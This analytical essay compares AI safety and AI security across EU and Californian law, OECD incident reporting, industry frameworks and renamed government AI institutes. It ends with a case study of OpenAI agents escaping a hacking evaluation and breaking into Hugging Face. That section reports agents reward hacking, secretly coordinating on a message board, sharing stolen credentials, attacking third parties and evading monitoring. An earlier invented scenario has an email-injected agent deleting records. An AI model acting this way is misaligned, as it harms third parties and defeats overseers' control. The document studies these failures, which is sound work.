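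A provider can't easily avoid the definition through the intended purpose it states, because the amended Act also counts any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a circular saw has two AI systems. One stops the blade when it detects a finger, so it is a safety component by purpose. The other sets the blade's speed to save electricity, so it is a safety component only if a wrong speed could hurt someone, for example by shattering the blade. An engineer would find out by doing a hazard analysis, so the definition gives safety engineers a fairly secure place in the EU's system.

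The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, also gives security engineers a role. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that high-risk AI systems meeting those requirements count as complying with the AI Act's Article 15 on cybersecurity, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers it. Much of the proof of an AI system's security can thus come from complying with a law that isn't specific to AI.

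#### The code of practice and California

The EU's code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Its "Safety and Security" chapter applies to the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers who sign it make separate commitments on safety and security. The safety measures include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse some requests and monitoring its use. The security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access.

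The chapter gives both the same purpose, to keep four main risks at an acceptable level: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The concern about loss of control came from alignment researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned that AI could escape human control, helped lead the drafting.

California's SB 53 goes further in merging them. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

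1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

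A security engineer would recognise the first as a breach. The fourth is the central case for alignment researchers and, unusually for a law about incidents, requires no injury or damage. The list is least useful to system safety engineers. For example, a model that gives a hospital wrong doses and kills ten patients would not clearly count as an incident, because nobody stole anything and the developer may not have lost control.

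The two documents also treat theft differently. Suppose criminals copy a model's weights but have not yet used them. Under the EU code, the developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California, the theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. The EU's rule seems better for prevention, because a warning is most useful before anybody runs the stolen model.

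### One form for two kinds of incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has written a common framework for reporting AI incidents. A common framework has to specify which facts everyone should record, and the safety and security communities want different ones.

An article on the OECD's AI website, *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, reports that recent work on standards has exposed tensions between people from product safety and people from security. (It gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.) Cybersecurity practitioners who join product safety groups become frustrated that the groups pay too little attention to attackers. But when these practitioners ask for detailed records of an attack, they can obscure what matters in an incident that had no attacker, such as a death caused by a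 leaf of lettuce when nobody had attacked the food supply.

A British traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated driver. In China, fraudsters allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition. In both cases, investigators need to know what went wrong and who was harmed. For the fraud, they also need to know how the trick works, how many criminals know about it and which other products share the weakness.

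Those extra facts affect who should see the report. Publishing a trick that criminals already use widely helps everyone else defend themselves, but if hardly anyone knows the trick, security people prefer to keep it quiet until the manufacturer has a fix. A public database of accidents doesn't usually face this choice, because a description of the misread shirt doesn't help attackers.

The article proposes either adding security-only fields to the OECD framework, or flagging security incidents and handling them through a parallel process. Both seem sensible, but they depend on someone recognising an attack. Because it is often uncertain at first whether an incident is an attack, the article also proposes a clear way to pass a case from safety to security.

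The article is useful evidence of a cultural divide because it comes from people who work on the problem, but it doesn't name a committee or describe a particular dispute. Its account is consistent with SC 42's closer ties to SC 65A than to SC 27, though neither the article nor those ties show how common the frustration is. The article says ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO are considering building on the OECD framework. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that a project proposed by the OECD has joined SC 42's programme, and lists AI incident reporting among the committee's new subjects. If this work leads to an international standard without the extra fields, security teams will probably keep using their own systems.

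### Industry frameworks as claims

Industry groups can take on a subject without a scope statement by publishing a list, starting a working group or selling a certificate. They often claim the subject as their own through the name they choose.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body known for assessing the security of cloud services, started an AI Safety Initiative in 2023. Ken Huang (2024), who co-chaired two of its working groups, wrote in an article also called *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that the initiative would begin with security and eventually cover both. Huang said that AI security has well-established terms, while AI safety is less explored and lacks common definitions. That is fair if AI safety covers everything Huang included, from biased recruitment and car crashes to superintelligence. But a functional safety engineer could reply that IEC 61508 has defined safety, harm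 and hazard for decades.

This looks like expansion in Gieryn's sense, since a security body took the word "safety" from neighbouring fields for a programme that began with its own speciality. In 2025 the Alliance added a certificate, launched with Northeastern University, whose holders can call themselves a "Trusted AI Safety Expert", and extended its assurance programme for cloud companies to AI. People without the certificate can still do the work, but it could influence employers who want to hire an "AI safety expert" and don't know how else to recognise one.

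OWASP, the software security organisation, has instead expanded by adding problems to its lists of top risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes misinformation, which covers a model's unintentional errors. It also includes "excessive agency", where an application gives a model more power than it needs, so the model can do damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". That wording would also fit a system safety document. A later OWASP list for agents adds "rogue agents", which depart from their intended function or scope.

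ATLAS, a catalogue by the American research organisation MITRE, keeps to security's traditional focus on attackers. It records techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, including planted instructions and jailbreaks, so accidents do not naturally belong in it. An engineer can use ATLAS to work out what an attacker might try, and OWASP's lists to see what could go wrong with or without an attacker.

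MLCommons, a consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, moved away from the word "safety". Its AI Safety working group published a trial benchmark in April 2024. By the time the full version appeared in December, the group had been renamed AI Risk and Reliability. Its subject was still much the same, as the benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, suicide and hate. Governments didn't begin renaming their AI safety institutes until 2025, so the group can't have been copying them. "Reliability" may appeal more to companies that buy AI, or describe the tests better.

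MLCommons later added a security benchmark that reuses the safety tests. It scores a model in ordinary use and again when testers attack it with jailbreaks, and the difference between the two scores is the resilience gap. A buyer can see how a model behaves for an honest user and how much of that good behaviour remains under attack, without anyone having to decide which score measures safety.

These groups also have different links to the formal committees. ISO lists OWASP as a liaison to SC 27 and MLCommons as a liaison to SC 42. The Cloud Security Alliance is a liaison to both, which fits its aim of covering both subjects.

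#### Weights under the heading of safety

Frontier developers include the protection of model weights in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, pairs dangerous capabilities with recommended levels of security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which combine a security standard to make the weights harder to steal with safeguards against misuse, mainly for weapons.

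The developers have a good reason to combine them. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the guardrails, so every other safeguard depends on preventing theft. Under these frameworks, the people who test a model for dangerous capabilities also help decide how well the security team has to guard it, whereas an ordinary company bases that decision on what a breach would cost the business. That resembles subordination in Abbott's scheme, though outsiders can't tell whether the security team works that way in practice.

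A company may count as "safety" the security it would have bought anyway to protect a very expensive asset. A reader can check for this by asking whether the framework's security measures get stricter as the model gets more dangerous, or only as it gets more valuable. Danger and value usually rise together, so the answer may not be obvious.

### Who has to hear about a deleted database?

In an invented example, a Belgian summer camp company uses an AI agent to sort its email and update children's records, including their allergies. A small software firm built the agent on a Californian developer's frontier model. A stranger sends the camp an email containing a hidden instruction, which the agent follows, deleting 4,000 records. Staff restore them from a backup the next day, and no child is harmed.

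The table shows how four definitions apply to this event and to a worse version in which a child dies because an allergy record is missing, assuming all the rules are in force.

| Definition | Who reports to whom | Records restored, nobody hurt | A child dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The software firm, to a national authority | Probably no report | Report, if the agent is high-risk |
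| AI Act, most capable models, with the code of practice | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | Probably no report | Report, if the developer learns of the link |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No report | Report only if this is "loss of control" |
| OECD framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Possibly an incident, or a hazard | An incident |

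artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a report when a high-risk system directly or indirectly leads to a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or an infringement of fundamental rights. The agent probably isn't high-risk, because sorting a camp's email is not one of the sensitive uses the Act lists. If it were high-risk, a regulator could argue that losing children's medical details, even for a day, infringed their right to data protection.

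The developer of the underlying model has a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article adds that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less reluctant to send one. One hijacked agent at a summer camp is unlikely to be serious enough for the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and the developer might never hear of it.

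Under SB 53, if the child dies, the developer has to decide whether it "lost control" of a model that followed instructions in an email. An alignment researcher would probably use that phrase for a model that resists correction, but this model was too obedient. A security engineer could answer that the developer did lose control, because a stranger was controlling the model.

If there had been no hidden instruction and the agent had deleted the records because it misunderstood a request to tidy up, hardly anything in the table would change. These definitions mostly depend on how much harm occurred, so whether an event counts as a safety or a security failure seldom affects whether someone has to report it. It has more effect on what the report should contain, as the OECD article argues. The European Commission has sought to align its draft guidance on serious incidents with the OECD framework,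 so the fields chosen for that framework could also affect compulsory reports.

The camp may still have to report the milder event, under a law that isn't about AI at all. EU data protection law treats the accidental or unlawful loss of personal data as a breach. The camp would have to tell the data protection authority unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk, which is hard to claim about children's allergies. (The Commission's draft guidance also deals with overlaps between the AI Act and other reporting duties, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes.)

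The software firm might have its own duty under the Cyber Resilience Act. From September 2026, manufacturers were due to start warning the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, the shortest deadline of any rule here. Whether this duty applies depends on whether the agent counts as a product under that law and whether an email containing instructions that lead a model to delete files has exploited a "vulnerability".

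## What changed when governments renamed their AI safety institutes?

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of the institutes that test advanced AI models for them. In Britain, research on AI that escapes human control continued under the new name and received more funding. The American institute has since lost its director and stopped publishing its research, but reports of both date from 2026, and it is hard to attribute either to the new name.

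### What each government announced

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

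Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is only partly right, because the institute had earlier counted biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also justified the change by saying it matched what the public expected of such a body. Other programmes in the same department would deal with bias.

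All the examples in the Munich press release involved people using AI to do harm. Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle added that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The audience had changed from a security conference to a legislature, but the difference between the two texts is weak evidence of boundary-work in Gieryn's sense because the statement was also a fuller account of the same policy.

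In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it three main kinds of work:

- testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- assessing American and foreign AI, including whether adversaries' systems contain backdoors
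- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His department did not rule out any subject, but its list of tasks for the renamed institute omits bias, misalignment and loss of control. The department's focus on "demonstrable" risks also made loss of control less likely to qualify, because in 2025 it was still mostly a prediction.

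The American centre has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump began a campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) recounts that when a reporter asked the homeland security secretary in November whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights, the secretary first replied, "We call it 'SI' around here".

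### What "security" meant

Kyle used "security" mostly to mean national security and crime, whereas security engineers usually use it to mean protecting systems and data. Someone can use an image generator on their own computer to make abusive pictures without breaking into any system. Security engineers are more familiar with cyber-attacks, but the institute mainly asked how much AI helps the attacker. Schneier would probably call most of this "security from AI".

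Muller's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (2025) found British policy confused on this point. Some people prioritised "AI safety", meaning protection against misuse, while others emphasised "AI security", meaning the defence of systems. By those definitions, most of the risks Kyle listed would be safety risks.

The American centre doesn't have "security" in its name, but some of its work was closer to what engineers mean by the word. Its tasks included developing guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems" and searching for backdoors, which is ordinary security work.

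OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database, describes the British institute's new name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The British government, however, had presented the change as a clearer focus and had named two subjects the institute would not cover.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in San Francisco in 2024 with ten members, which described themselves as technical organisations aiming to "advance AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The membership stayed the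 same, with Britain as coordinator.

The network therefore dropped "safety" without adopting "security". Its members probably find it easier to agree on measurement, since their own names differ. Singapore and Canada still have AI safety institutes, while France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. Evaluators could use most of this advice to test a model either for bias or for whether it helps with cyber-attacks.

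### What critics expected

The experts who spoke to Axios in February 2025 worried that a narrow definition of safety would leave out bias and other ethical concerns. Britain and the United States had just declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for "inclusive" and "ethical" development. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, although the field also includes work such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models. But he doubted the change of name would matter much, because earlier policy had been "largely ineffective anyway".

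The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was less concerned about bias than about malfunction. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that all the harms in the British announcement had a clear perpetrator, and compared this focus to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The group didn't mind American policymakers copying the name, provided their institute covered technical failures as well as misuse.

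Others expected the institute to move closer to the military. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw a shift from "safety" to "national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a move towards using frontier AI in defence. This interpretation goes beyond the announcement, which gave the laboratory a role in assessing risks.

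### Did the British work change?

The worry that the renamed institute would stop working on AI malfunctions has proved largely wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, three months after the renaming, covers six kinds of risk. Cyber misuse, criminal misuse and dual-use science fit the security focus of the renaming announcement. The other three, which go beyond that focus, are autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and society's resilience as AI spreads.

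The autonomous systems team studies whether models can get around the controls on them and whether they are inclined to try. It maps the risks with fault trees and STPA, two methods from system safety engineering. It had also built a 50-task benchmark to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Much of this work probably began under the old name, because the team would have struggled to do it all in three months.

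The label did little to constrain the research. For example, in one planned test, a model would try to insert weaknesses into an AI developer's code that made the model weights easier to steal, without the human monitors noticing. The test combined a theft problem familiar to security engineers with a deception problem familiar to alignment researchers. The institute expected to find the weak points by drawing control diagrams, as a system safety engineer would.

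The AI Security Institute's alignment team said it studied AI that acts autonomously, outside human control, in ways that could lead to "egregious harm". It wrote that no known technical measures would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence. The team planned to draft safety cases, find the gaps in them and turn those gaps into problems that specialists in other fields could solve.

After the renaming, the AI Security Institute offered new funding for alignment research. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) describes a call with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, open to cryptographers, complexity theorists and cognitive scientists, among others. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and a total fund of £27 million. New partners joined at that point, so the increase from £15 million doesn't measure the government's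 own spending.

Its later publications are just as mixed. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published both a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee and tests of a model's hacking ability. Although the institute had ruled out "freedom of speech", it still covered politically sensitive subjects, as in a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI's hacking ability and whether humans could keep control of it. Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*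 (2026) quotes the directors as saying that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were highly uncertain. They also warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations.

This evidence is limited because a research agenda or a letter shows what managers consider important, not how staff divide their time. Figures on how many staff work on each subject are hard to find, so a gradual move of staff from alignment to crime could go unnoticed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing technical talent into government despite paying less than companies, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

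### Did the American work change?

The old American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine new models before release, according to *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. In early 2025 it also issued draft guidelines on risks such as biological weapons. Lutnick kept voluntary agreements and tests for biological risks in his list of tasks for the renamed institute. The task of promoting American interests abroad was a much clearer change.

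Some evidence therefore supported each of two early interpretations. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that a core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition.

The larger disruption came in 2026:

- **June:** a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
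- **July:** the director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving no permanent head (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, covers the departure).
- **October:** Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.
- **November:** an Associated Press investigation found that the centre was tiny, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) summarised. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

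These changes affect an evaluator's independence more than either new name does. They also make the comparison hard to finish, because when a centre stops publishing, outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped working on a subject or just stopped discussing it.

### Name, budget or minister?

The table separates changes that governments announced with the new names from later ones.

| Change | When | Most likely source |
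|---|---|---|
| Britain creates a criminal misuse team | February 2025 | Announced with the name |
| Britain rules out a focus on bias | February 2025 | Announced with the name |
| British alignment fund reaches £27 million | February 2026 | Budgets and outside partners |
| British institute moves to the Cabinet Office | July 2026 | A new prime minister |
| US centre takes on foreign regulation | June 2025 | Announced with the name |
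| US centre's director leaves | July 2026 | A resignation |
| US staff start reporting to the White House | By November 2026 | The White House |

Even the changes that coincided with a renaming were not necessarily caused by it. Kyle could have created the crime team without removing "safety" from the institute's name, and Lutnick's priorities came from a new administration.

The British reorganisation has affected work on bias more than work on alignment. The government removed bias from the institute's focus, and Kyle said that other parts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would handle it, but in July 2026 Burnham's government abolished the department. According to the Institute for Government, the department's functions were split three ways, with responsibility for AI going to the centre of government. The fairness programmes may have survived the move, but these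 changes still give the experts' fear about bias more support than the fear about malfunction.

### What the state can grant

In Abbott's terms, each government used its authority to change a jurisdiction on paper. But staff at the British institute continued to study misaligned AI, partly with methods used by system safety engineers. The new name, like the American lawyers' agreements with other occupations, doesn't reliably show who does what at work.

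The new name may even have protected the research. The Center for AI Policy noted that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan issue in the United States. Under a security label, alignment researchers could take government money without defending the word "safety". This effect is plausible, but there is no good evidence that anyone planned it.

Other people also still use whichever label they like. In September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what OpenAI's escaped agents meant for Britain's "AI safety framework". American journalists call the centre in Washington a safety, security or testing agency.

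Under either name, the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. A change in the law could affect the division of work more than the renaming did. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are also jointly planning how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident.

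## Was the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion a security failure or an alignment failure?

The intrusion was both a security failure, because OpenAI had left out precautions that would probably have stopped it, and an alignment failure, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break in. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. Hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and some also took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

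The argument since then has mostly been about which of these facts explains the event, and so about what AI companies should fix first.

### What OpenAI called it

Hugging Face was the first to describe the break-in, on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. It titled its account "Security incident disclosure", according to the software developer Willison (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. It filed its post under "Security" and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", though it also listed better alignment among the things it needed to work on. By 24 July a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that this was "an important moment for AI safety".

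On 26 August, OpenAI published a long account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company wrote that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and named four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, had separate chapters called "Lessons for Security" and "Lessons for Alignment".

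In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue", but now attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI was now presenting the incident as one example of what misalignment can do, whereas in July alignment had been one item on the list of repairs after a security incident.

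A change like this could be boundary-work, and some people in security suspected a motive. SecurityWeek took the word "misalignment" to imply that such incidents were not OpenAI's "fault". But calling an incident misalignment is a poor excuse, because OpenAI both trains and isolates its models. The change also has two possible explanations that are more ordinary.

One is new evidence. After July, the company reviewed millions of records of its models at work and found that cheating had increased during training. The other is that the September page had to cover more kinds of event. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes agents posting unwanted material on other people's websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". Posting it doesn't require breaking into a site, so "security incident" would have been an odd heading.

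OpenAI also acted on the alignment explanation by delaying its largest planned training run. In August the run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment. This makes it harder to dismiss the new wording as public relations.

The choice of label can still affect what the public learns. In September, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026), and called it misalignment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Companies have had decades to work out when to announce a security breach, but OpenAI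 was still writing its rules for disclosing misalignment.

The September disclosures also included 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to unlisted addresses on image-hosting sites. By the traditional definition, this is a loss of confidentiality and therefore a security failure, whatever the agents were trying to do.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, gave a third description that accommodates both sides, saying that a malfunction had led to a cyberattack.

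### Who investigated what

OpenAI divided the outside review in the same way as its technical report.

| | CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Security | Testing and control of AI models |
| Subject | What the models did on the networks of OpenAI, Hugging Face and others | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Terms | Retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers | Took no payment; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
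| Where the results went | Into OpenAI's own investigation | Into a separate public report, and OpenAI's investigation |

In Abbott's terms this is a division of labour. Each part needed the other, because network records can show which server an agent reached and the agent's written reasoning gives evidence of why it went there. It is less clear whether the groups had equal standing. OpenAI was the client in one case and the host in the other, so it settled the boundary, and neither profession had to win an argument about it.

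Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand full transcripts. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs.

That left OpenAI to give the public account of how its staff had handled the warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents meant to work alone had found a way to leave one another messages on a shared board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same board, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. When the agents caused an outage a week later, the people leading the response did not know the board existed. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new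 board by the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrated on these missed signals. A system safety engineer probably would too, because the signals resemble the late shutdown in Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis. Some staff knew about the message board, but no one stopped the agents in time. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI identify changes to its procedures, though it was working for the lawyers. OpenAI did not name a system safety specialist among its reviewers.

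According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations. Outsiders could search the training data for similar incidents, and could remove parts of the data and retrain to see whether the behaviour changes. This would extend the reviewers' remit from what the agents did to why training produced that behaviour. METR has an interest in the proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate for the work, but it does address a gap in the July review.

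### The security argument

Stated briefly, the security argument goes like this:

1. Known precautions would have prevented the intrusion.
2. OpenAI had not taken them.
3. The intrusion was therefore a security failure.

OpenAI largely concedes the second premise. It already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents used inside the company, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. It had also switched off some safeguards for them, because they were meant to measure how much hacking the models could do.

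The most specific support for the first premise is OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators had improved the monitors using what they learned from the event, an advantage July's version would not have had. An alert also doesn't stop a run by itself. Responders investigated the alert of 27 June, and the on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

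The case for better isolation is stronger. The agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about, so OpenAI couldn't have installed a fix. But security engineers have long used separate layers of protection because any one layer may have an unknown flaw. OpenAI says in its report that fundamentals such as isolation and giving each program as little access as possible "remain as vital as ever". The first premise is therefore probably true, though it can't be tested.

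Some security people go further and say that the models only did as they were told. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote that solving the test and attacking a third party "were the same instruction once you removed the guardrails". This view has some merit, because OpenAI had asked its models to exploit software and they did.

The agents' own reasoning counts against this view, though. One noted that "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", meaning Hugging Face. Others saw what the group was doing and refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical". If agents with the same kind of assignment could refuse, the assignment didn't require the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although they realised it was out of scope.

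The Cloud Security Alliance also called this behaviour "reward hacking", which is one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. So even a security body's explanation of the event depends on an idea from alignment research.

### The alignment argument

Others argue that the intrusion was an alignment failure, because the models did something nobody intended and better containment would leave them just as inclined to do it. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the intrusion a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that "We need to fix the training pipeline", and added that nobody knows how.

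OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but its training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high score. Probing of this kind and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the intrusion. This is good evidence for the alignment reading, because it connects the behaviour to training that took place before the agents encountered Hugging Face.

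The test itself was also at fault. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. These tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups task by task:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. A more carefully checked test would probably have produced much less trouble. But an impossible task explains only why agents looked for another way to pass, not why so many of them were willing to attack another company to find one.

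The premise about containment is harder to assess, because the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure seems to depend heavily on the setting. In an evaluation that OpenAI designed afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to do so when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The tendency is less alarming if better instructions mostly remove it.

A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents in the attack at about 700. If the customer version had, hypothetically, reduced this to seven, the attack could still have succeeded, because in July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. Instructions also don't change the trained model, so the tendency could return wherever someone omits them, as OpenAI did here.

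OpenAI's August report called the intrusion an "outlier scenario", caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic". Later events partly support this criticism. By late September the company had found nothing else as severe, but it had notified dozens of third parties about other misaligned activity.

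### Prevention and cause

The weak point in the security argument is its assumption that if a precaution would have prevented the intrusion, the lack of that precaution caused it. A better lock would have prevented many burglaries. The owner may have been careless, and the insurer may refuse to pay, but the police still try to identify the burglar.

The step also proves too much, because the same reasoning works for everything else that would have prevented the intrusion.

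| What could have prevented it | Evidence | Whose failure that would make it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | The agents got out through a shared service | Security engineers' |
| Training that didn't reward cheating | Probing increased during training | Alignment researchers' |
| Removing tasks that nobody could solve | 93 percent of the tasks discussed were unsolved ones | The test designers' |
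| Stopping the run on 27 June | Responders had already found the message board | Incident responders' and their managers' |
| Fixing the flaws at Hugging Face | The agents exploited them | The victim's |

Few people would accept the last row as a description of what went wrong, although it has the same form as the first. If we know what would have prevented the intrusion, we know where somebody could have intervened. To choose among the rows, we also need to know who had a duty to intervene and how easily they could have done it.

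The alignment argument has a similar weakness. The agents' willingness to attack doesn't show that training was the best place to stop them. Monitoring may have been a better one, because OpenAI knew how to switch on a monitor, while nobody knows how to fix that willingness if Mowshowitz is right.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, with alignment researchers explaining why the agents tried to break into Hugging Face and security engineers explaining why they succeeded. The security reading seems to me the stronger judgement on OpenAI's conduct in July, because the company already had much of what it needed to prevent the break-in. The alignment reading is more useful for predicting what comes next, because engineers can isolate a test environment but not an agent whose users want it to work with email, files and websites.

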